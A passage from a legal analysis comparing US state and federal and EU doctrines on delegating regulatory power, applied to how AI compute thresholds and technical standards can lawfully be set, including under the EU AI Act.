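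EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes and let non-critical users draw on the stocks as well. It did not disclose the size of the stocks, but they appeared from the record to be at least as large as the whole allocation for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore the law.

The court first accepted that NRDC could sue. Each person's estimated lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, but NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably develop cancer because of the rule. A group challenging an AI threshold as too lax might need a comparable estimate, and it would have far less data to base one on.

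NRDC lost on the merits because the court held that the parties' decisions were not "law" that a federal court could enforce. If they were, Randolph reasoned, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed countries to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's approval. He avoided this problem by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation. He gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If the three countries later met and agreed to a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit, he reasoned, nobody would think they had changed American law.

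*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris a week after the ruling, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. Randolph's speed-limit example is indeed too easy, because his imaginary treaty did not specify how countries would save fuel. The Montreal Protocol expressly left the parties to decide how much methyl bromide to permit, and Congress had told EPA to grant exemptions only as far as the Protocol allowed. If the parties' decision had no legal effect, it is hard to see how EPA could have permitted any methyl bromide. EPA had stayed within the parties' tonnage, so the court did not have to decide what would happen if an agency authorised twice as much.

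One could treat the tonnage as an outside event that Congress made an exemption depend on, much like the tobacco growers' vote in *Currin*. The comparison is imperfect because the growers could only accept or refuse a rule, while the treaty parties chose a number. But treating the tonnage this way would let a court enforce the number without enforcing every condition diplomats attached to it.

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". He relied mainly on the point that the parties' decisions filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting its words. He contrasted them with a 1966 agreement among airlines, which another court had used as evidence of what "embarking" meant in an older treaty on injured passengers. On this view, if an AI treaty banned models with "dangerous capabilities", American judges might consult a definition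 its members adopted later. But if the treaty only said that members would agree on a compute threshold each year, that threshold would probably not bind American developers by itself. Edwards also left open whether the United States must obey the rulings of an international tribunal whose authority it has accepted by treaty.

Congress has used both kinds of incorporation for the Montreal Protocol. It told EPA to follow the phase-out schedule for methyl bromide "as in effect on October 21, 1998", which is static. It also defined the Protocol to include "adjustments" adopted by the parties, apparently including later ones. The parties can make adjustments without a new Senate vote. NRDC and EPA agreed that the 2004 decision was not an adjustment, so the court did not rule on whether that definition is constitutional.

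### The eight factors in Texas

A state law on AI thresholds would have to satisfy the limits on delegation in that state's own constitution. The best-known state test for private bodies comes from the Texas Supreme Court's decision in *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen* (1997). In 1993 the legislature let a growers' organisation create a private foundation to eradicate the boll weevil, an insect that was costing Texas cotton growers about $20 million a year in lost crops. Growers in each zone voted on whether to join and how much to pay, and elected a member of the foundation's board. A grower who paid more than ten days late had to destroy the crop. In the Lower Rio Grande Valley, growers voted to end the programme after 21 months, but the foundation kept billing them for $9 million of debt.

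The court found it hard to say whether the foundation was public or private. It settled on private because the legislature had given authority to people with an interest in the outcome. It then weighed eight factors:

| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the state meaningfully review the body's actions? | No, because no official could review the charges or the debt |
| Does the body represent the people it affects? | Yes, through the growers' votes |
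| Does it only make rules? | No, it also applied them to individual growers |
| Do its members have conflicting interests? | Yes, they grew cotton themselves |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | Yes, but the court could remove those powers and keep the rest |
| Is the delegation narrow? | Unclear, since the purpose was narrow but the cost and duration were not |
| Do its members have special expertise? | Not necessarily, though the growers' representation excused this |
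| Did the legislature give it enough guidance? | No, especially about charges and debt |

The court struck down the law because it failed "a majority" of the factors. Only four of the eight weighed clearly against it, so the court must also have counted either the lack of expertise it had excused or the criminal powers it had set aside. Because the factors have no fixed weights, judges have a lot of freedom and lawmakers cannot easily predict the result. Still, the ruling seems to have done less damage than some people feared. According to *Delegations to Private Entities*, the legislature soon amended the law so that the programme could continue.

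The Texas judges were more accepting of technical standards. They praised the National Electrical Code, which an industry association writes and some states had adopted in "existing or future versions". They contrasted the growers' board with an association of electrical contractors, inspectors and manufacturers writing such a code. An AI standards body with a similarly mixed membership and no power to punish anyone would probably do well under their test, even if it updated its own standard, but it would be at much greater risk in Pennsylvania.

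The Texas court thought that state judges had historically been more willing than federal ones to strike down delegations. But Wecht and McIntyre (2023) attribute Pennsylvania's recent run of delegation cases to coincidence, not to a difference in doctrine, and their view carries weight because Wecht wrote the *Protz* opinion. The Texas test has more factors than the federal one, but it can also be more lenient. A private body need not satisfy all eight, so one that no official could overrule might survive in Texas if it did well on the others. A federal court would probably find that such a body was not subordinate.

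## The EU's Meroni doctrine on delegating to agencies

The Meroni doctrine reserves wide policy discretion for the institutions that the treaties created. It comes from *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), a judgment about a levy on scrap metal. An EU agency with power to choose a compute threshold would therefore face the objection that the choice is too big for an agency to make, an objection that American courts seldom accept.

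### The scrap levy

The High Authority was the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. In the 1950s the Community was short of scrap iron, and imported scrap cost more than local scrap. To keep the imports from driving up the price of all scrap, the High Authority made every steel company that used scrap share the extra cost, including those that bought only local scrap.

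The Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers and the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalization Fund, two private-law bodies in Brussels, ran the scheme. The Fund fixed the contributions. If a firm did not pay, the High Authority issued an enforceable order at the Fund's request, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union in a related case.

Meroni was the name of two medium-sized sister companies in Italy. They did not pay the sums the Fund had calculated, and in October 1956 the High Authority ordered them to. They asked the Court to annul the orders, arguing that nobody had properly explained the calculations. According to *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021), a study of the Court's archives, they also complained that big Italian steelmakers dominated the Brussels bodies and would drive small firms out of business. The US Supreme Court had a similar worry about large coal producers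 in *Carter Coal*.

At first, the High Authority argued that it was not responsible for what the Brussels bodies decided, and that it had given few reasons for its orders because it had delegated the work. This defence was unwise because it came close to admitting that nobody answerable under the Treaty had set the levy.

Advocate General Karl Roemer, an independent adviser who proposed a ruling to the judges, was fairly open to delegation but wanted companies to keep the legal protection they would have had if the High Authority had done the work itself. According to Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, he would arguably have accepted the scheme if the High Authority had set criteria by which a court could check the rate. The judges annulled the orders, as he had advised, but set stricter limits on delegation than he had proposed.

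### Four conditions and the reason for them

The judgment allows an institution to delegate to an outside body on four conditions:

1. The institution can pass on only powers that it holds itself.
2. The recipient must have the same duties as the institution and face the same court review. The Treaty made the High Authority state its reasons and publish certain data, but the High Authority had required neither from the Brussels bodies.
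3. The institution must delegate by an express decision, because a court will not presume that it has given power away.
4. The powers must be executive and clearly defined, so that a court can check their use strictly against objective criteria that the institution has set.

Lawyers still argue mostly about the limit on discretion. The Court reasoned that giving a body wide discretion "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate", and so moves responsibility for policy to a body the Treaty did not make responsible. The High Authority had kept the power to refuse approval of the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court thought this was not enough, presumably because an institution that can only reject a rate has not really chosen it.

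Patrin points out that fixing the rate mattered a great deal to the companies that had to pay it, though it may sound like a technical job. Choosing a compute threshold is similar because it also determines which developers bear the cost of reducing risk.

The Court limited discretion to protect what EU lawyers now call institutional balance. Each institution must act within its treaty powers and not encroach on the others (EUR-Lex, *Institutional balance*). The Coal and Steel Treaty had set objectives that could conflict, such as low prices and a normal return on capital, and had given the job of deciding which came first to institutions that could check one another. The Court called this balance a "fundamental guarantee" for the companies subject to the Treaty, which they would lose if a private body could set the priorities.

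The judges raised institutional balance on their own initiative. The legal scholar Merijn Chamon has argued that their main concern was protecting private parties in court, not the division of power among institutions. The difference matters more now than in 1958 because EU courts can now review what agencies do, so a doctrine meant only to protect litigants could have become much less strict. Judicial review does less to answer the objection that an agency is making policy that the treaties assigned to the Commission, the Council or Parliament.

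### Romano and binding rules

In *Romano* (1981) the Court seemed to forbid agencies to make any binding rules. A committee of national government representatives had decided which exchange rate to use when converting an Italian pension into Belgian francs, and the Court held that the committee could not adopt "acts having the force of law". According to *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini 2025), lawyers took this to mean that EU agencies could issue only non-binding decisions.

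Read that way, *Romano* would have barred any EU agency from setting AI thresholds, however narrow its powers. But the Court was partly concerned that the treaties of the time did not clearly let anyone challenge such a body's acts in court. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, expressly allows such challenges.

### The power to ban short selling

The Court reconsidered both precedents in a dispute about short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply before returning them. In 2012, after the financial crisis, the EU adopted common rules on the practice. Article 28 of those rules let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict or ban short selling in an emergency, even in a country whose own regulator had chosen not to act.

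The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to strike down Article 28. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* suspects that the British government cared more about its financial industry than about constitutional balance. Its legal case had four parts:

- ESMA had more discretion than *Meroni* allows.
- ESMA could adopt general rules, which *Romano* forbids.
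- The Treaty provides for delegated acts and implementing acts, and so by implication rules out giving similar powers to an agency.
- Article 114 of the Treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the single market, does not cover decisions aimed at particular firms.

Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen advised the Court to annul Article 28, but his objection was to the use of Article 114. He thought the emergency powers went beyond harmonisation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation* (2013). When ESMA overrides a national regulator, he reasoned, it replaces a national decision with an EU one and does not bring national laws closer together. He suggested the EU could have used Article 352 instead. Article 352 requires every government's agreement, so the United Kingdom could have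 vetoed the power.

The Court rejected all four British arguments in January 2014. On *Meroni*, it found that the law limited ESMA's discretion enough:

- ESMA may act only against a threat to the orderly functioning of markets or to financial stability. The threat must have effects across borders, and national authorities must have failed to deal with it adequately.
- It must consider whether the measure would significantly reduce the threat and whether it would do disproportionate harm to the markets.
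- It must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, and notify the national authorities.
- Its measures expire after three months unless it renews them.

These limits tightly control the procedure and duration of a ban, but control the central judgment much less, because experts can disagree about whether falling prices threaten financial stability, and a ban protects some investors at the expense of others. The Court seems to have accepted this because ESMA has specialist knowledge and its measures are temporary. An agency's power to halt the release of one dangerous model for three months, on conditions listed in the law, would be much closer to what the Court approved than a power to set a permanent compute threshold.

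The Court answered *Romano* by noting that the Treaty now lets people challenge agencies' "acts of general application", which implies that agencies may adopt them. It used similar reasoning on delegated and implementing acts, finding that the Commission is not the only possible recipient of binding powers because several Treaty articles presuppose that agencies can have them. Simoncini thinks the Court should have explained more fully what follows from the agencies' new status, and she has a point, because a right to challenge agencies' rules shows that agencies may make some rules but not which ones.

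The Court held that Article 114 lets the legislature choose how to harmonise, particularly in technically complex fields. The legislature may create an agency to help, and may provide for measures about a specific product where general laws would not keep the market unified. This part of the ruling would support an EU law that let an agency make decisions about individual AI models.

### Banco Popular and the Commission's signature

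Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest banking group, ran short of cash in June 2017 as depositors withdrew their money. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared that it was failing or likely to fail. The next day the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, adopted a plan to sell the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the plan less than an hour later. Depositors kept their money, but shareholders and some creditors lost their investments.

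EU law calls such a rescue or orderly break-up "resolution" and the plan a "resolution scheme". The SRB prepares the scheme and sends it to the Commission, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary parts. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission may also ask the Council to object on certain grounds, such as that resolution is not in the public interest. If either institution objects to other discretionary parts of the scheme, the SRB has eight hours to make the required changes.

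The investors argued that the SRB had really made the decision and the Commission had rubber-stamped it. In 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled that the arrangement complied with *Meroni* because the SRB made the technical assessments while the Commission was responsible for the discretionary ones. But it also held that investors could sue the SRB over the scheme, because the scheme had legal effects of its own.

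The Commission appealed, and on 18 June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its favour in *Commission v. SRB*. A scheme is not binding until the Commission endorses it, so investors have to sue the Commission. They can still argue in that suit that the scheme was unlawful, because the Commission takes responsibility for the SRB's reasons when it approves them. The Court also refused to separate the technical parts of a scheme from the discretionary ones, calling the two "inextricably linked". That seems realistic, because someone choosing between selling a bank and splitting it up has to estimate what its loans are worth and also decide who should bear the losses.

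The ruling also gave the clearest account so far of "broad discretion". The term means, in particular, discretion over the fundamental issues of a policy area, which involves reconciling objectives that sometimes conflict. An agency can exercise such discretion in deciding a single case as well as in making a general rule. An EU agency therefore could not avoid the doctrine by designating dangerous AI models one at a time if each designation required it to decide how much risk society should accept.

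The High Authority could refuse the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court still ruled against the scrap scheme in 1958. The Commission has more power over the SRB, because it can also insist on changes to the discretionary parts of a resolution scheme. This legal difference may matter less in practice, since the Commission has only 24 hours to study a failing bank and will find it hard to form its own view. The legal scholar Filipe Brito Bastos criticised the General Court for letting the Commission refer to the SRB's reasons, because nobody can then tell whether the Commission exercised its own judgment.

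Investors may also find it hard to sue the Commission. In *Sberbank of Russia PAO v European Commission and Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court rejected a Russian bank's challenges to both the scheme and the endorsement. The endorsement was binding, but according to Mondaq's *No Standing Without Direct Legal Effect*, a claimant must show that it directly affects the claimant's legal situation and leaves no discretion to whoever carries it out, which Sberbank could not do. The Commission's endorsement therefore identifies who is responsible, but not everyone who loses money can necessarily have the decision reviewed.

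### When an agency may decide alone

The Court ruled on 11 December 2025 that the SRB can take some binding decisions by itself, which had been in doubt since *Banco Popular*. The Latvian bank ABLV had brought the case. In February 2018 the US Treasury had proposed to designate ABLV as a money-laundering concern, and the bank could no longer make payments in dollars. Ten days later the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail. The SRB agreed, but decided on the same day that resolution was not necessary in the public interest.

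ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to take a formal decision against resolution. The question was partly whether it could do so without the Commission's approval, as Budinska noted in *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine?*. The Court held that it could and gave two reasons why *Meroni* did not prevent this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest December 2025* (2026). First, the SRB only has to find that the legal conditions for resolution are not met. It does not have to choose how to rescue the bank, the step that involves most of the balancing of interests. Second, a refusal ends the procedure without imposing measures or spending money.

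Dominique Laboureix, who chairs the Single Resolution Board, welcomed the confirmation that it can refuse resolution "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

The first reason is weaker than it looks. One condition is that resolution must be necessary in the public interest, and judging that surely takes discretion. The Council can overrule the SRB if it finds that resolution is in the public interest, but no political institution has to agree if the SRB finds that it is not. The Court replied that the law sets objective criteria for this judgment too. But the same criteria apply when the SRB decides in favour of resolution, and in that case the Court thought the Commission and the Council had to be involved.

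The second reason is better, though it has an awkward consequence for AI. It suggests that an EU agency could decide alone that a model does not need a licence, while a decision that it does need one might require the Commission's endorsement. Developers would then get a second opinion before a burden fell on them, but the public would get none if the agency wrongly cleared a dangerous model. Sberbank could not show that it was directly affected, and a worried citizen would probably struggle to do so too.

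### Whether Meroni has eroded

Simoncini argues that the doctrine has eroded in practice, because agencies shape rules that they may not formally adopt, and in law, because the Court has accepted more and more discretion while insisting that it still applies the 1958 test. Writing before the ABLV judgment, she also thought the Court had left two models of accountability in place. ESMA may act alone if the law sets precise conditions, whereas the SRB needs the Commission's endorsement. She suggested that the choice between them should depend on how much discretion is involved. The ABLV ruling largely fits her suggestion, though the Court also considered how the decision affects people.

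The opposing view is that *Meroni* still decides how the EU builds its agencies. Patrin calls the doctrine "still very much alive" and points to the powers of newer banking agencies. The Single Resolution Board is good evidence for this, because legislators brought the Commission and the Council into its procedure expressly to respect the limits on delegation. Without those limits, there would have been little reason to add two more institutions and three deadlines measured in hours to a procedure for rescuing a bank overnight.

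The EU authorities for securities (ESMA), banking and insurance draft technical standards, which the Commission then adopts as delegated or implementing acts. The regulations that created these authorities require the standards to be technical and to involve no strategic decisions or policy choices, a condition that clearly reflects *Meroni*. The Commission normally has three months to decide whether to endorse a draft. If it wants to change the content, it must first send the draft back to the authority, which has six weeks to respond. The Commission can then amend or reject the draft.

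Formally, this arrangement respects the doctrine, because the Commission makes the rule and a firm contesting it in court challenges the Commission's act. But the agency chooses the wording and most of the figures, and the Commission has to take extra steps to depart from them. The political scientist Madalina Busuioc, whom Simoncini quotes, saw "a gap between the treaty text and legal realities" in this procedure.

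Both views are partly right about these standards. *Meroni* has not kept policy judgment out of the agencies, because setting a capital requirement for banks is a policy choice even if the law calls it technical. But it does ensure that an institution named in the treaties can reject a standard and must answer for the result. That safeguard is more useful if the Commission has enough expertise to disagree with the agency. If the Commission relied on an AI agency for all its knowledge of model testing, it would have legal control of the threshold but little idea of when to use that control.

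The doctrine has the least effect on guidance. Agencies publish non-binding guidelines, but a regulator or firm that departs from them may have to explain why, and the agency may publish the names of those that do not comply. The EU's aviation safety agency issues detailed product specifications that the legal scholar Paul Craig describes as "regarded as binding by the industry". An AI agency could probably publish a recommended threshold in the same way, and many developers would follow it to avoid trouble.

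In a French banking case in 2021, the Court of Justice held that it could review the European Banking Authority's guidelines when a national court asked it to. A firm still cannot ask the EU courts to annul the guidelines directly, because they are not legally binding. It can challenge them only through a national court case in which they matter, and a firm that follows the guidelines to avoid trouble may never have such a case.

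Simoncini proposes that the Court stop separating political from technical tasks. An agency could then exercise discretion if the legislature had already set the priorities and made the policy choices, and legislation would specify who is responsible for what. The proposal is sensible because even a technical assessment can require value judgments. It would also bring EU law closer to the American intelligible principle test. The EU would then have the same difficulty as the United States in deciding how much policy the legislature must settle before delegating the rest.

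### The American rules compared

The scrap levy closely resembles the American charge for universal telephone service. In both schemes, a private body calculated what each company in an industry had to pay, and a company argued that the body had too much power. The US Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the telephone charge.

The scrap scheme might have had some chance in an American court. The High Authority could refuse the Brussels bodies' decisions, and American judges have often treated the power to refuse as the most important control. A challenger would have replied that the High Authority, unlike the coal commission in *Adkins*, could not change the rate, and that big steelmakers were regulating their competitors. The court in Luxembourg found the power to refuse insufficient because the discretion was too wide to delegate.

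The private company's part in the telephone scheme would probably have fared better before the Court of Justice than the scrap scheme did, because the company follows detailed instructions and makes no policy. Its role is close to the "clearly defined executive powers" that *Meroni* allows. The FCC's own part would be harder to defend if the FCC were an EU agency, because it decides which services deserve a subsidy.

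EU and US law differ most on delegation to public agencies. Congress may let EPA decide how much harm from air pollution is too much. An EU agency could hardly receive that power without the Commission's endorsement, because it would have to settle a fundamental question of health policy. The same applies to an instruction to set whatever compute threshold adequately protects the public. An EU agency could, with much less legal risk, measure whether a model exceeds a score that the legislature or the Commission has already chosen.

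The EU and US also treat agency independence differently. Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss almost anyone who heads a US agency with binding power over private conduct. The Meroni doctrine has no rule about dismissal, so EU legislation can protect an agency's experts from politicians as long as the politicians keep the main policy choices. An expert on an EU board would therefore probably have more job security than an American counterpart but less discretion.

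## Thresholds and technical standards under EU law and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a binding compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Parliament and the Council wrote the figure into the law but told the Commission to update it. The Meroni doctrine does not prevent this, because it restricts delegation to bodies that the treaties did not create. The treaty articles on delegated and implementing acts set the Commission's limits instead.

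### Delegated and implementing acts

Under Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the Commission's delegated acts may supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law, and that law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. A delegated act must also be general, so the Commission could use one to change a threshold for everyone but not to single out one developer.

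Article 291 covers implementing acts. Member states normally carry out EU law themselves, but a law can give the job to the Commission when it must be done the same way everywhere. An implementing act might prescribe the form on which developers report their training compute. It cannot change the law itself, so the Commission needs a delegated act to replace a figure such as 10²⁵.

National governments have more control over implementing acts than over delegated acts, because the Commission normally has to submit a draft implementing act to a committee of their representatives. Parliament has no vote on that draft. The Commission adopts a delegated act after consulting national experts, and either Parliament or the Council can then veto it. According to EIPA's *Delegated act or implementing act* (2020), a briefing from a training institute for European officials, governments therefore tend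 to favour implementing acts, and Parliament tends to favour delegated acts.

The veto over delegated acts is hard to use. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not only of those who vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, they have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. By late 2020, the two institutions had blocked only 15 delegated acts in more than a decade and had never revoked a delegation.

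In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to classify some nuclear and gas projects as sustainable investments, which angered many members of Parliament. An attempt to block the act failed by 328 votes to 278, with 33 abstentions (Krenn 2022). Blocking it required 353 votes, a majority of all members, so the opponents would have lost even if everyone who abstained had joined them. Under the same rule, a contested AI threshold could become law even if most of the members voting opposed it.

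### What only the legislature may decide

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what counts as an essential element in *Parliament v Council* (2012). The EU's border code required guards to prevent illegal crossings and allowed "additional measures governing surveillance" to supplement its non-essential elements. In 2010 the Council used this power to make rules for joint patrols at sea. The rules allowed guards to stop, search and seize ships, and to take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Court let Parliament sue even though it had not opposed the rules when it had the chance.

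The Court annulled the rules. It considered that deciding what guards may do to people at sea requires weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for the legislature. Powers to detain people and seize vessels could also interfere seriously with fundamental rights. The Council and the Commission had argued that legislators decide what is essential, but the Court held that the answer depends on "objective factors amenable to judicial review". It also gave little weight to the Council's description of some of the rules as "non-binding" guidelines, since every patrol's operational plan had to include them.

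The judgment does not list the objective factors, and its reasoning is rather circular. An element is essential if it requires a political choice, and a choice is political if it belongs to the legislature.

In *Dyson v Commission* (2017), a maker of bagless vacuum cleaners challenged the test behind the EU's energy labels. The legislature wanted the labels to show how much energy an appliance consumes in use, but the Commission had laboratories test vacuum cleaners with empty dust containers. The Court of Justice held that measuring consumption in use was an essential element of the legislation, which the Commission could not disregard. The General Court annulled the labelling rules the next year. A delegated act on AI could fail in the same way if the law aimed at what models can do in practice and the Commission chose a test that left out the tools people normally use with them.

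The other dispute concerned the EU legislature's limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, which was 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the Commission introduced road tests in 2016, it let cars emit 2.1 times that amount at first, or 168 milligrams. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and the General Court held in 2018 that the limit was an essential element that the Commission could not loosen. The Court of Justice set that ruling aside in 2022, but only because the cities had no right to bring the case. The legislature expressly gave the Commission power to change the AI threshold but had given it no such power over the diesel limit.

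Austria lost its challenge to the Commission's rules on nuclear energy and fossil gas in September 2025. The legislature had told the Commission to write technical criteria for sustainable activities, and the General Court found that the Commission had stayed within that power, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025). The National Law Review reported that the criteria were not essential elements of the legislation. The General Court of the European Union (2025) restated that judges reviewing complex assessments look for factual mistakes, manifest errors and misuse of power, and do not substitute their own view. American courts review an agency's technical choices in roughly the same way.

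René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the decision on gas and nuclear power was too controversial for a delegated act. The General Court dismissed his case because he was not entitled to bring it. His argument has some force, since the disagreement about nuclear power was not mainly about technical criteria. But if controversy made an element essential, opponents could stop the Commission from setting almost any figure by objecting strongly enough.

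### The threshold in the AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The compute figure did not change. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the text as of 27 July, under which a model can be classed as posing systemic risk in three ways:

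- Its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption that it has "high impact capabilities".
- Tests, benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has such capabilities, whatever its compute.
- The Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in an annex include the model's size, its autonomy and its number of users.

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They do not need a licence. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

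A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, as Pinsent Masons explains. Few developers are likely to succeed, judging by a similar provision in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. That law presumes that a platform above certain thresholds for users and company value is a "gatekeeper". ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption, but the Commission found its arguments not substantial enough, and the General Court upheld that finding in 2024.

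The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It may also supplement the benchmarks and indicators, so it could probably add a test score alongside the compute figure. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations, as some in the industry have asked, would very likely be lawful, because legislators decided that the most capable models should carry extra duties, what those duties are, and why the figure should change. A threshold of 10²¹ would be much harder to defend, because it would impose duties meant for a few companies on the developers of many modest models. A threshold so high that no model reached it would also be much harder to defend.

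The purpose of the power also limits the Commission. If it raised the threshold merely to save European developers money, a court could annul the change for pursuing the wrong objective. But the state of the art can justify a change in either direction. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the case for a higher threshold grows as those models improve and a model trained with 10²⁵ operations falls behind. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the threshold. Judges would probably accept either choice if the Commission explained it well.

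So far the Commission has chosen neither. In August 2025 it was planning to brief national governments on an update to the threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, but that the Commission had made no commitment.

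A government could ask the EU courts to declare that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the Commission was two years late with a delegated act on chemicals that disrupt hormones. The General Court rejected the Commission's argument that it first had to study the economic effects. However, the law in that case set a deadline, while the AI Act requires a new threshold only "when necessary", which gives the Commission considerable room to wait. Legislators who want a threshold kept up to date should include a date for each review.

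### The AI Office and the scientific panel

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission and has no legal personality of its own. The AI Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. A demand for documents from the Office is therefore a demand from the Commission, and a developer who objects must sue the Commission. Meroni does not apply because the Commission has not delegated power to an outside body.

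EU law limits delegation inside the Commission only lightly. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), one commissioner had ordered an inspection of a company on behalf of the whole Commission. The Court of Justice accepted this because the commissioners remained jointly responsible and the authorisation covered management measures, not decisions of principle. On that reasoning, the commissioners should adopt a new threshold together, though an official may sign a request for documents.

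The EU AI Office can escalate from demanding information to evaluating a model, with access to its source code if necessary, and finally to requiring the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

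The 2026 amendments expanded the Office's supervisory role, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported. Christoph thinks the Office has too few staff for its existing work and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. No legal doctrine on delegation can fix a staff shortage. Keeping the power inside the Commission also has a political drawback, because the same commissioners who set the threshold handle trade disputes with the United States and campaigns to help European industry.

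The scientific panel adds some independence. The Commission selects its members, who are experts and must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then designate the model as having systemic risk or evaluate it, and can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

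The panel's alerts do not bind anyone, so it needs no policy-making power to issue them, and they raise no Meroni problem. But the Commission does not have to act on them. For example, the panel could warn about a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations that did well on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. If the Commission disagreed and the model did not otherwise meet the legal conditions, the developer would have no extra duties. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for rejecting an alert would make it harder to dismiss one quietly.

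### How a private standard becomes part of EU law

The AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Engineers need more exact specifications, which in the EU usually come from harmonised standards.

A harmonised standard takes four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to a European standards body, stating what the standard must cover and setting a deadline. A committee of national governments votes on the request first.
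2. The body accepts the request and drafts the text. For AI the work falls to CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards organisations. Much of the drafting is done by experts from companies, and the national organisations vote on the result.
3. The Commission checks the text against its request.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a product which meets the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

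The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so a revision has no legal effect until the Commission cites it too. US agencies must also specify the edition when they incorporate a standard by reference. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Three judgments have made it hard to regard these standards as purely private documents. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the builder of a Dublin youth centre had used crushed rock containing pyrite, a mineral that swells, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such rock, which it could do only if the standard was part of EU law. The Court held that a standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, because the standard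 determines whether a product gets the presumption and because the Commission requests the standard, supervises its development and publishes the reference to it.

The Court left the standard voluntary, so a manufacturer can prove compliance in other ways. Nor did the standard bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the rock was good enough under the contract of sale. A developer whose model met a harmonised AI standard could therefore still lose a contract dispute with a customer.

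In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking challenged a compulsory standard. EU law limits a cigarette's tar emissions to 10 milligrams and requires laboratories to measure them by a method from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under this method, a machine draws on the cigarette while tiny holes in the filter let in air. Smokers cover many of the holes with their lips and fingers, so they inhale more tar than the machine records.

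The Court of Justice upheld the law but ruled that the ISO method could not bind the general public, because the EU had not published the method in the Official Journal. It could bind tobacco companies, which could get an official copy from their national standards organisation. An EU law could probably require AI developers to use an unpublished test on the same basis. Citizens who thought the test missed a danger could argue that it did not bind them.

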